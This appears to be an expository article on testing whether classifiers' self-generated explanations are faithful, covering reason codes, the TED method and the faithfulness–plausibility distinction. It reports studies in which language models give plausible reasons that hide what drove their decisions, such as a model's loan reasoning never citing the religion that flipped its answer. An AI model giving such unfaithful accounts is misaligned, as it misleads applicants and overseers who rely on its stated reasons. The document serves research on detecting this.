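# Evaluating the Faithfulness of Classifiers' Self-Generated Explanations Against Ground Truth

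## What a self-explaining classifier produces

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The assigned category is called the label. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "western grebe", a film review "negative" or a loan application "reject". Many classifiers output only a label. A self-explaining classifier also outputs a reason for the label, called a self-explanation.

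A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes one well-known method, LIME, which randomly alters an input and fits a second, simpler model to the results. The simpler model stands in for the original, although the two may reach their predictions by completely different mechanisms. The survey uses "self-explaining" broadly, to include attention weights, which are numbers that a neural network computes while making a prediction and that researchers often read as a measure of each word's importance. In a narrower usage, only a reason that the classifier itself outputs counts as a self-explanation.

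Suppose a bank's classifier rejects a loan applicant because of their postcode but outputs "salary too low" as its explanation. A different postcode would have led to approval, even at the same salary, whereas a higher salary alone would not have changed the decision. A low salary may be a good reason to refuse the loan, and a loan officer might have refused it for that reason, but the explanation is inaccurate because salary did not determine the classifier's decision.

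Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave language models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion flipped the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. In its written reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, and never cited religion. The effect was small over 2,500 applications, with the model approving applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a factor.

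### The forms an explanation takes

"Salary too low" is a reason code, an entry from a list drawn up in advance. The example adapts one from Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), whose *TED* method trains classifiers on such codes. Their list for a loan officer includes "insufficient salary", "too much existing debt" and "incomplete application". The classifier can report only reasons on the list. If the bank's list has no entry for postcodes, a classifier that decides by postcode cannot report that it does so, however well it is trained.

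Highlighted words are selected from the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives the example of a hostile film review in which the highlight for the label "negative" is "extraordinarily horrendous". A fuller highlight would add the reviewer's refusal to "waste any more words on it", which also shows a low opinion. In a photograph, the classifier marks a region of the image instead. For example, a classifier that outputs "western grebe" might mark the patch around the bird's red eye. Highlights and regions can point to anything in the input, including a postcode, but the reader has to work out what about the marked part mattered.

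A classifier can also output a set of named concepts, or attributes, such as "long white neck, yellow beak, red eye". Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, point out that experts have to annotate these attributes and someone has to revise the list whenever a new class is added. They trained a model that writes sentences instead.

Free-text explanations are written in sentences and can include facts that appear nowhere in the input. The standard examples come from natural language inference, a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected human explanations for this task. In one example, an adult holds a stick in the premise and walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis. The label is "contradiction"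 and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, is also free text, though researchers introduced it mainly to improve the answers.

### From annotator rationales to explanations on request

Human explanations were first used in machine learning to help train models. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) worked with 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. In 1,800 of them, an annotator highlighted the phrases that justified the label, on average between eight and nine per review. Zaidan and colleagues called these phrases rationales and used them to train a classifier that output only labels. They made copies of each review with one rationale deleted, and trained the classifier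 to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original.

Training adjusts a model until its outputs fit the training set, a collection of examples with known labels. A model can fit these examples by memorising them, so researchers score it on a separate test set. Zaidan and colleagues used 200 reviews for theirs. Prediction accuracy is the share of test examples the model labels correctly. In their experiment, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% with the largest training set.

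Such figures mean little without the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would reach. It is 50% for two equally common labels and about 33% for three. It is higher when some labels are more common than others. If 60 of every 100 rejected applicants in a test set have "salary too low" as their reference explanation, a classifier that gives that explanation for every rejection will match the reference 60% of the time without having learned anything about individual cases.

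A classifier can score well above chance without relying on the intended evidence. In natural language inference, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis, and so cannot compare the two sentences, reaches 67% accuracy because certain words in the hypothesis tend to go with certain labels. These shortcuts did not carry over to explanations when Camburu and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only network to write them. On the first 100 test examples, it produced 6.83 correct explanations, counting partial credit, while the same kind of network trained on labels got 66 labels right. The sample is small and the researchers did the grading themselves, but the gap is about tenfold.

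By then classifiers had begun to output reasons. The model that Hendricks and colleagues built in 2016 wrote sentences about 200 species of North American birds, but it learned from descriptions that people had written for another purpose. For *e-SNLI*, 6,325 crowdworkers wrote explanations specifically for the labels. By 2021, Wiegreffe and Marasović had counted 65 datasets of human textual explanations. They list three uses for them: giving models extra training signal for predicting labels, teaching models to produce explanations, and providing references for scoring the explanations that models produce.

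Large language models removed the need for a special dataset. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) notes that an instruction-tuned model can write an explanation for its label without any example explanations. The usual procedure, according to *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026), is to prompt the model for an answer and then for a justification.

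### Which comes first, the label or the reason

Answering first and then justifying the answer is one of three orders in which a classifier can produce a label and an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a formula for each order. In these formulas, x is the input, y is the label, z is the explanation, and p(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input.

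| Order | Formula |
|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | y drawn from p(y \| x), then z from p(z \| x, y) |
| Explain, then predict | z drawn from p(z \| x), then y from p(y \| x, z) |
| Both at once | y and z drawn together from p(y, z \| x) |

The last row is less distinct than it looks. Since p(y, z | x) equals both p(y | x) × p(z | x, y) and p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), a joint model may still work in either order. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so either the label or the explanation has to come first. In the jointly trained models that *FRAME* (2022) describes, the label comes first. Hind and colleagues come closer to producing both at once by merging the label and explanation code into a single category, such as "reject, salary too low", which the classifier predicts.

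Terminology also varies for the explain-first order. In Sun's formula, the label depends on both the input and the explanation. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) uses "explain-then-predict" only for systems in which the label depends on the explanation alone, and puts chain of thought in a separate category.

In the loan case, if the classifier outputs "reject" before "salary too low", the explanation cannot have caused the rejection, though it could still describe the cause accurately. Siegel and colleagues distinguish between these two properties, influencing an answer and accurately describing how the model reached it. If the explanation comes first and the classifier still has the application as input, the postcode can affect the label directly, bypassing the explanation. Hiding the application when the classifier predicts the label prevents this, so "salary too low" does produce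 "reject", but the postcode may have produced "salary too low". Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, report a related criticism of such systems, that a model can hardly write a reason for a label without first implicitly choosing the label.

Joint training does not guarantee a link between the label and the explanation either. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a large enough network could learn to label and to imitate human reasons equally well without the two tasks sharing any information inside it. They quote the developers of one such model, who warn that it might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

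Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models generate better explanations before or after predicting a label. Camburu and colleagues found 34.68% of explanations correct when their model predicted first, counting only cases with a correct label, and 49.8% or 64.27%, depending on the design, when it explained first. Label accuracy was 83.96% when predicting first and just under 82% when explaining first. Order was not the only difference, since they chose the predict-first model for its label accuracy and the explain-first models for the quality of their text. Wiegreffe and colleagues got the opposite result on commonsense questions with three answer choices. They gave a separate classifier only the generated explanation and the choices. It found the right answer 62.00% of the time with explanations from a joint model and 53.47% with explanations from a model that had never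 seen labels.

In large models, the order of answer and explanation can change the decision. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, asked models to match captions to images and changed only whether the prompt asked for the answer or the reason first. On one version of the task, where guessing scores 50%, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B was right 42.5% of the time when it answered first and 71.5% when it gave its reason first. On the mirror-image version, answering first did better, at 82.5% against 55.5%. Order made little difference on easier questions about images. For text, *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that order significantly changed GPT-4's label accuracy on three datasets, mostly in favour of predicting first, but made no significant difference for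 Gemini 1.5.

A reason that influences the answer should change some answers when it comes first. Large differences between the orders are therefore doubtful evidence that the explanations are not causally tied to the decision, although Liang and colleagues take them as a sign of this. Stable answers prove little too. Another model in their study, LLaVA, gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time on one version of the task because it nearly always chose the first image, and it was right in 0.8% of cases. Explanations can also stay much the same when their position changes. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), language models selected largely the same passages as evidence whether they wrote the explanation first or last, with an average overlap of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical selections.

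### Two questions a reference could answer

To score the bank's classifier, someone might ask loan officers to write a reason for each rejection in the test set. For our applicant, an officer writes "salary too low". The classifier gives the same explanation and scores a point, although it rejected the applicant because of their postcode.

The officer has explained why "reject" is the right label, but has no information about why the classifier output it. Hendricks and colleagues distinguished these two kinds of explanation in 2016. A "justification" explanation relates the label to visible evidence, for example, that a bird is a western grebe because it has red eyes. An "introspection" explanation describes how the model arrived at its output, for example, that the bird is a western grebe because filter 2, a component of the network, has a high activation. They aimed to produce justifications,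 which they thought were more useful to people without expertise in computer vision.

Researchers collect reference explanations in a way that limits them to justifying labels. The *e-SNLI* crowdworkers received two sentences and the correct label, and explained why the label was correct. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the words that indicate whether someone should see the film. Neither task involved a model's decision, and the same references can be used to score models built years later. Hind and colleagues state that their method replicates a human expert's reasoning and does not probe a model's reasoning.

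People can identify the passages that support a review's verdict, but more than one selection can be acceptable. When Zaidan and colleagues had two paid students annotate the same reviews, the first student's highlights overlapped 69.6% of the second's, but the second's overlapped only 42.3% of the first's, largely because the first student marked twice as many phrases. In a few reviews, one annotator cited a passage as praise and another cited part of it as support for a negative verdict.

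The two questions can have the same answer. A classifier that rejects low earners because of their salaries, and outputs "salary too low", gives a reason that is both good and true of itself. Siegel and colleagues expect this to be common when an accurate model performs ordinary commonsense tasks. But comparing outputs with the loan officers' references can't distinguish that classifier from the one that uses postcode, because both output the same label and code for this applicant. Distinguishing them requires an experiment on the classifier, such as changing the postcode while keeping the salary the same.

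## Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's prediction. For example, if a classifier rejects an applicant and gives the reason "salary too low", changing the applicant's postcode can test whether that explanation leaves out a factor that affected the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers often measure it by comparing the explanation with human ones. Correctness is whether the explanation gives a true and adequate reason for the right answer, regardless of what the model did.

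Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that much later work adopts. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, separated faithfulness from correctness, since an argument can solve the task without being the one the model used. Papers use different terms for these concepts. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, uses "correctness" to mean truth about the model, which is faithfulness under the definitions above. Some papers use "explanation accuracy" to mean agreement with human explanations. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of networks that process graphs, objects to that term because an explanation can resemble a human's without containing the model's reasoning.

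### How the three come apart

In each row of this table, the bank's classifier rejects an applicant.

| Case | Good reason to reject | What drove the rejection | Explanation | Faithful | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three hold | Low salary | Salary | "Salary too low" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful but implausible | Low salary | Postcode | "Postcode" | Yes | No | No |
| Plausible but unfaithful | Too much debt (the salary is adequate) | Postcode | "Salary too low" | No | Yes | No |
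| Correct but unfaithful | Low salary | Postcode | "Salary too low" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faithful to a wrong prediction | None | Salary, against a threshold set too high | "Salary too low" | Yes | Yes | No |

If explanations are scored against the loan officers' references, the correct but unfaithful explanation gets full marks and the accurate report of the postcode gets none. In the last row, the officers would have written a reason to approve the loan, so an accurate explanation of the classifier's mistake would score nothing. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) makes the similar point that when a model misclassifies a text, the right explanation may point to completely different words from those an expert would select.

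The entries in the "plausible" column also depend on the reader. "Salary too low" convinces someone who has not checked the salary, but not an officer who can see it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms persuade a layperson, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but the prediction is based on something like the number of days since the patient's last visit. A doctor who finds the explanation medically sensible may accept the prediction without further checks. The paper also gives an arithmetic example of a faithful but implausible explanation. If a model has memorised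 that 5! is 120, a faithful explanation would be that it recalled the answer, which does not help a student who wants to learn how to compute 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

### The argument against human judgement

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should use human judgement to evaluate faithfulness. Their argument about people's ratings of explanations runs as follows:

1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a person has to know how the model reached its prediction.
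2. People who knew that would not need the explanation.
3. So where people need explanations, their ratings cannot measure faithfulness. The ratings measure plausibility.

For the same reason, they add, people cannot supply the examples that would train a model to explain itself faithfully. A separate argument covers gold labels, the human-supplied answers that researchers treat as right:

1. A method of explanation should work for a model's wrong predictions as well as for its right ones.
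2. Gold labels reflect people's views about what the model should do.
3. So a score that relies on gold labels favours explanations that fit those views, which again is plausibility.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes the true explanation of a prediction, which depends on the input and the model, from a region that a person marks in an image, which depends on the input and its label.

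Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, demonstrated this with a linear model that classifies handwritten digits. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so a display of these products shows its whole computation. They changed one weight for each digit so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to every digit's score. The classifications did not change, and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the result of a standard test, which checks whether the most important pixel lies inside a box drawn around the digit, fell from 100% to 0%. One could object that a good explanation of why the model chose 7 over 1 would leave out the top left pixel, because it raises all the scores equally and so doesn't affect the choice. Whether it should be left out depends on what the explanation is for, which the box test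 can't determine.

Some researchers score explanations by whether they help people use a model well. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this as a measure of faithfulness, using a thought experiment about a heat map, which scores each word of a text for importance. The map highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they tend to accept the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. They therefore perform better with the map than without it, even though the highlights carry no information about which words the model used. Any correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the model's correctness, however small, will improve users' performance in this way.

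The thought experiment works as an argument against using user performance as a measure, but the premise that people who understand a model do not need explanations is too strong. Researchers can train a model to follow a rule they chose, then check whether its explanations report that rule. They can also learn one fact about a model without understanding the rest, such as that changing the postcode reverses a decision. The argument therefore rules out judging an explanation by how good it looks, but not by what people learn from building the model or experimenting on it.

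### Three assumptions behind existing tests

A model's reasoning can't be observed directly, so a test of faithfulness has to link it to something observable. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions that earlier work used to make this link, and left it to later research to determine whether they are valid.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. But one program can compute factorials by multiplication while another looks them up in a table. The two programs give the same results for every number in the table, yet faithful explanations of them would differ.

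Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. A method would then be unfaithful if it gave different explanations for nearly identical inputs with the same output. Suppose a bank's classifier rejects everyone who earns under 20,000, and rejects higher earners if their postcode is on a list. Two applicants from a listed postcode earn 19,990 and 20,010. The classifier rejects both, the first because of salary and the second because of postcode. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that such changes in reasoning are common in neural networks, and that a shared label is weak evidence of shared reasoning. With two possible labels, a model that reasoned at random would repeat its label half the time.

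The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It underlies tests that erase the highlighted words and check whether the prediction changes. Camburu describes a toy model of film reviews that breaks it. The model outputs 0.9 if a review contains "very good", failing that 0.7 for "nice", failing that 0.6 for "good", and 0 if it finds none of these. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." scores 0.9. Deleting either "very" or "good" lowers the score by 0.2, to 0.7. Deleting both also lowers it by 0.2, not 0.4, because the contribution of each word depends on the other.

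Even when the model's rules are fully known, the same review has more than one defensible explanation, because "drove the prediction" can mean different things. The smallest set of words that produces 0.9 by itself is "very" and "good". Another method, Shapley values, averages the effect of adding each word to every possible selection of the other words, and assigns 0.417 to "good", 0.367 to "nice" and only 0.116 to "very". "Nice" gets a large share because it would have mattered if "very good" had been absent.

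### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that a method is unfaithful, by finding an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this search always to succeed, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and therefore loses information. By the pigeonhole principle, the explanation and the reasoning will diverge on some inputs. If there are twenty reason codes for thousands of routes to a rejection, for example, some routes must share a code.

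An explanation can lose information and still be true. "Salary too low" can cover many different salaries and be true of each. An explanation becomes false when the list has no entry for the real reason and the classifier has to output something else. The argument is stronger against demanding complete explanations than against demanding true ones. The practical case for degrees of faithfulness does not depend on this argument. If one counterexample is enough to fail a method, a method that misleads on one input in a thousand gets the same verdict as one that highlights words at random.

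Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead whether a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. Faithfulness could vary by model and task, so a method might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering. It could also vary across inputs, so a bank might trust its reason codes for applicants well below the salary threshold and distrust them near it. Jacovi and Goldberg leave developing a scale as a challenge to the field.

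*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises their framework for leaving the practical details under-specified. It proposes measuring how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of the model's behaviour on related inputs, which gives a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Other measures give different scores, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it. Sun trained models to score better on one measure of the faithfulness of chain of thought and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to others.

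### When a human reference can be evidence

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction. Human references are meant to identify the features that determine the label. They can be evidence about the model only if there is reason to think it uses the same features.

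Suppose salary is the only feature in the applications that predicts the right decision. A classifier that is nearly always right must then be using salary, so the explanation "salary too low" correctly names the feature behind its rejections. This inference holds only if nothing else in the application predicts the right decision, not even a postcode that reveals roughly what people earn, and the classifier is more accurate than it could be without salary.

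Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to guarantee both conditions. Starting from images with two possible labels, they kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. They then altered the images according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to one class. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 80% if r is 0.8 and 50% if r is 0.5. A model with a higher expected accuracy must be using the watermark. A model could exceed this limit by luck on a small test set, but the probability falls quickly as the set grows.

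Without the flipping, the inference can fail. An earlier dataset paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and its creators treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on this dataset and found that it was accurate on the background alone, but also on the animals alone. In *AttributionLab* (2023), two objects in each image predicted the label, but the network had learned to use only one.

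Even when the conditions hold, they support less than a high agreement score suggests. If the maximum accuracy without salary is 60% and the classifier reaches 80%, it must use salary for some applicants but may be guessing for others. A classifier that attached "salary too low" to every rejection would also match all the references. Its explanations would name the right feature as long as salary determined every rejection, but they would stay the same if the classifier started using postcodes instead. The evidence that the classifier uses salary comes from the design of the data and the accuracy of the classifier's labels, not from the officers' opinion.

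Ju and colleagues offer a different, partial defence of human references. Many post-hoc methods never use human explanations, so if their output resembles what people highlight, the resemblance may come from the model. This defence is much weaker for self-explanations, because a classifier trained on human reasons can learn to reproduce them directly. It can also fail for post-hoc methods, since, as Wang and Wang point out, a method that only detects edges in an image can score well against human-marked objects without depending on the model.

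An explanation's disagreement with human judgment is poor evidence that it is unfaithful. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then replaced the questions with blanks. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. A person would normally cite the question when explaining an answer, but a faithful explanation of this model might often leave it out. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, changed the model and kept the explanation method fixed. They trained two versions of a chest X-ray classifier, the first so that its heat maps fell inside the areas radiologists had outlined and the second so that they fell outside. For one lung condition, the maps hit the outlined area at a rate of 0.11 in the original model, 0.58 in the first version and 0.03 in the second.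 Prediction quality barely changed, at 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because the training acted directly on the maps, it is unclear how much it also changed the evidence the model used. Either way, the scores cannot be used to tell whether a low score comes from a fault in the explanation method or in the model.

### Whether language models favour plausibility

Agarwal and colleagues argue that training pushes language models' explanations towards plausibility. The models learn from trillions of tokens of human-written text, which rewards human-like answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the models to produce responses that people rate highly. The raters can tell whether an explanation is coherent but cannot see the computation behind it, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this training could conflict with faithfulness.

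*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, describes how such a conflict might arise. They imagine a film review that calls a history of Iran interesting but says the reviewer was "disappointed" that it was so short. A classifier wrongly labels the review negative because of the word "Iran", and would have labelled it positive if the film had been about Hawaii. People avoid giving such reasons, so a classifier trained to imitate human highlights learns to mark "disappointed" instead, which makes the prejudice look like an innocent mistake.

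These are arguments about incentives, and neither paper measures whether more plausible explanations are less faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) provides some evidence to the contrary. It compared several language models on two tasks, using GPT-4o to rate plausibility and a causal test to score faithfulness. The two scores rose together, and models trained to follow instructions tended to score high on both. However, the sample of models was small, and more capable models may simply do better on every measure. The study also compared different models, so it does not show that a model's more convincing explanations are more likely to be faithful than its less convincing ones.

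Agarwal and colleagues think the right balance between faithfulness and plausibility depends on the use. They say a doctor needs faithfulness, while a student learning arithmetic benefits more from plausibility. In their second paper, Jacovi and Goldberg oppose pursuing plausibility at all, because they argue that users want to understand a decision rather than be persuaded of it. Treating correctness separately narrows the disagreement. A student who asks how to compute 5! needs a correct derivation, and a convincing but wrong one would be harmful.

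### Whether existing tests suit self-explanations

In a position paper of July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues call the self-explanations of language models "highly plausible, questionably faithful" and argue that existing tests are unsuitable for measuring their faithfulness. Their first reason for doubting that the explanations are faithful is that a language model, they claim, generates an explanation in the same way as any other text and so has no access to the process that produced its answer. They add that asking for an explanation may change the decision, and that models tend to flatter users and make things up.

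Their objections to the tests follow Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, which undermines the model assumption. It can also change its answer when someone removes a comma, so inputs that look similar to people may not be similar for the model, contrary to the prediction assumption. A model may also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, contrary to the linearity assumption. Some models still predict a sentiment after researchers delete every word that expresses one. Altered inputs may also read unnaturally and cause a model to refuse, or contain artificial patterns that it can exploit.

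Randomness and sensitivity to commas make the tests harder to run, but not impossible. Researchers can repeat each prompt and compare how often each answer appears. With enough loan applications, they can measure even an effect as small as the one Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion. They can also make irrelevant edits as a control. If changing the postcode reverses 30% of decisions and moving a comma reverses 5%, the postcode has an effect beyond the model's general instability. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves recommend that tests account for both problems.

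The objection about ignored inputs partly supports the tests. If an explanation credits certain words but the prediction stays the same when they are removed, Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. It is not proof, because the model may have a second sufficient reason. For example, a classifier that rejects applicants for either a low salary or a listed postcode will still reject someone with both if their salary is raised above the threshold, even though the explanation "salary too low" was true.

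Even if models lack access to their own processes, a model could learn to describe its decisions accurately, as an outside observer could. Experiments are needed to test whether it has done so, and Herrewijnen and colleagues report none of their own.

They suggest judging self-explanations partly by actionability, meaning whether the explanations help people make better decisions. Faithfulness still has to be measured, since they also hold that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That condition seems too strict for some of the uses they propose. If a loan officer checks "salary too low" against the application before deciding, the explanation needs to be correct, and it matters less whether it describes the classifier. But an applicant who wants to know why the bank's classifier turned them down needs a faithful explanation.

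## Reasons chosen from a fixed list

Reason codes are the easiest explanations to score, because a code either matches the reference or it doesn't. Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED), which IBM researchers published in 2018 and 2019, trains classifiers on such codes. Hind and colleagues compare it to training a new loan officer. A supervisor goes through past applications, giving the right decision and the reason for each, until the officer can decide new cases and explain them in the same terms.

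Ordinary training data consist of pairs (X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the label. TED adds an explanation E to each pair, so a training example might be a loan application, the label "reject" and the explanation "salary too low". The set of possible explanations must be finite, but an explanation can be a broader judgement that doesn't mention the input's features, such as "loan information is not trustworthy". The test examples also have explanations, so researchers can score E the same way they score Y. Explanation accuracy is the share of test cases in which the predicted explanation matches the reference.

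In *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019) describe the goal as estimating

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) p(e | y, x)

This is the earlier formula for a joint model, with e in place of z, and it does not require the classifier to produce the label first. The probabilities describe the experts who supplied the training data. A perfect estimate of p(e | y, x) would predict the reason a loan officer writes for a rejection, regardless of why the classifier rejected the applicant.

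### Three ways to train the classifier

The simplest version of TED predicts classes that combine a decision with a reason, such as "reject, salary too low". Suppose doctors recommend treatment A for two reasons, treatment B for two others and treatment C for a fifth. The three labels become five classes: A1, A2, B3, B4 and C5. Any classification algorithm can learn these classes, and a short program then splits the predicted class back into a treatment and a reason.

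Multi-task learning predicts the label and explanation as separate outputs. In the image experiments by Codella and colleagues, one network had shared layers that extracted visual features, followed by separate layers for each output. Training minimised loss_Y + λ loss_E, where loss_Y measures errors in the label, loss_E measures errors in the explanation, and λ sets how much the explanation errors count.

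The third version looks up similar past cases. A network turns each input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (64 in these experiments). For a new input, the program finds the k training examples with the nearest embeddings and averages their labels and explanations, giving closer examples more weight. Codella and colleagues also trained embeddings on pairs of examples, so that examples with the same explanation would be close together. For a matching pair with embeddings f_a and f_b, the loss is 1 − cos(f_a, f_b), which is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction. For a pair that should be apart, the loss is max(cos(f_a, f_b) − m, 0), which penalises only pairs whose similarity exceeds a margin m.

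### The original results

The aesthetics and odour results come from an earlier version of the work, *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* by Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018). These results are average errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Reference explanations | Best explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 4 reasons for 9 possible moves, generated by rules | 96.3% accuracy |
| Loan repayment | 8 reasons, generated by rules | 99.4% accuracy |
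| Skin lesions | 47 groups, made by a non-expert | 44.7% accuracy |
| Photo aesthetics | 11 ratings, averaged over 5 people | Error of 0.186 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Odour | 19 ratings, averaged over 49 people | Error of 3.35 on a scale from 0 to 100 |

For tic-tac-toe, the moves and reasons came from four rules applied in order: complete a line, block the opponent's line, threaten to complete one, or take an empty square. Combining the four reasons with the nine squares gives 36 classes. The network got both the move and the reason right in 96.3% of test positions, and the move in 97.4%. A network trained on moves alone got 96.5% right, which is four fewer correct moves on a test set of about 450 positions.

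The loan data covered about 10,000 real applications and recorded whether each borrower fell at least 90 days behind, but contained no explanations. Hind and colleagues generated explanations from two rules with three conditions each. The rules matched only 72% of the real outcomes, so the researchers changed the remaining labels to agree with the rules. Two of the eight reasons recorded which rule a good borrower satisfied, and the other six recorded which conditions a bad one failed. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicted 99.4% of the reasons and 99.6% of the altered labels. The researchers say these figures "may be artificially high".

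The skin-lesion images show melanoma, a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis, or a benign mole. The best multi-task network reached 44.7% explanation accuracy, compared with 41.1% for a network trained only on the 47 groups. But the multi-task network's diagnoses were right only 65.4% of the time, and calling every lesion a benign mole would be right for 67% of the full dataset. A nearest-neighbour version had the highest diagnostic accuracy, 73.3%, with an explanation accuracy of 33.7%.

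The evidence that sharing information between labels and explanations improves the explanations is weak, although Codella and colleagues conclude that sharing clearly helps. Five of the nine values of λ they tried produced lower explanation accuracy than training on the groups alone. With 600 test images, each figure also has a margin of error of about four percentage points, roughly the size of the gain.

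About two thirds of the odour ratings in the training data were below 6.57 on a 100-point scale, so an error of 3.35 is large relative to most of them. Sorting the ratings into low, middle and high thirds, coded −1, 0 and 1, gives a fairer comparison. Always guessing the middle would give an average error of about 0.67, while the best models reached 0.44 for aesthetics and 0.45 for odour. The best odour result came from an embedding trained only to predict pleasantness, the label in that task, so training on the explanations brought no measurable benefit. For aesthetics, training on both the label and the explanations reduced the error from 0.204 to 0.186.

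### Why the figures differ so much

The number of reasons cannot explain the gap between 96% on tic-tac-toe and 45% on skin lesions, because the tasks have similar numbers of classes (36 and 47). Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) tested the effect of the number of reasons directly in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* by increasing it from 9 to more than 30 in a loan task. The explanation accuracy of random forests stayed close to 100%, but two other algorithms became unstable, and their average accuracy fell to 50% in some settings.

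A bigger difference is that simple rules generated the tic-tac-toe and loan reasons from the same features that the classifier received. The classifier only had to rediscover those rules, and in the 2020 experiments it could do so with few examples. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers removed 90% of the training explanations and used a model to predict the missing ones.

Human explanations are less regular. To imitate this, Hind and colleagues added random variation to the reasons, as if loan officers disagreed about what counts as high debt or sometimes misread a figure. Accuracy fell gradually, and the best algorithms stayed close to an "oracle" that knew the original rules. Even the oracle lost accuracy, because no classifier can predict random disagreement. Low explanation accuracy may therefore partly reflect inconsistent reference explanations.

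In *Collaborative Human-AI (CHAI)*, Codella, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe how a non-expert grouped the skin-lesion images within each diagnosis by how similar they looked. Lesions in the same group therefore look alike, but that is not a clinical reason for calling one melanoma. The aesthetics and odour ratings have a similar limitation. People rated how musky or burnt a molecule smelled, but nobody asked them why it was pleasant.

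Each group belongs to one diagnosis because the sorting was done within diagnoses, so the explanation "melanoma group 7" states the label without giving a reason for it. Guessing evenly among the 47 groups would be right 2% of the time, and guessing only among the correct diagnosis's groups would be right about 7% of the time. A stronger baseline is a network trained only on diagnoses, which reached 26% by copying the group from the most similar training images. Much of the 44.7% was therefore achievable without training the network on groups.

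### Counting all cases or only correct labels

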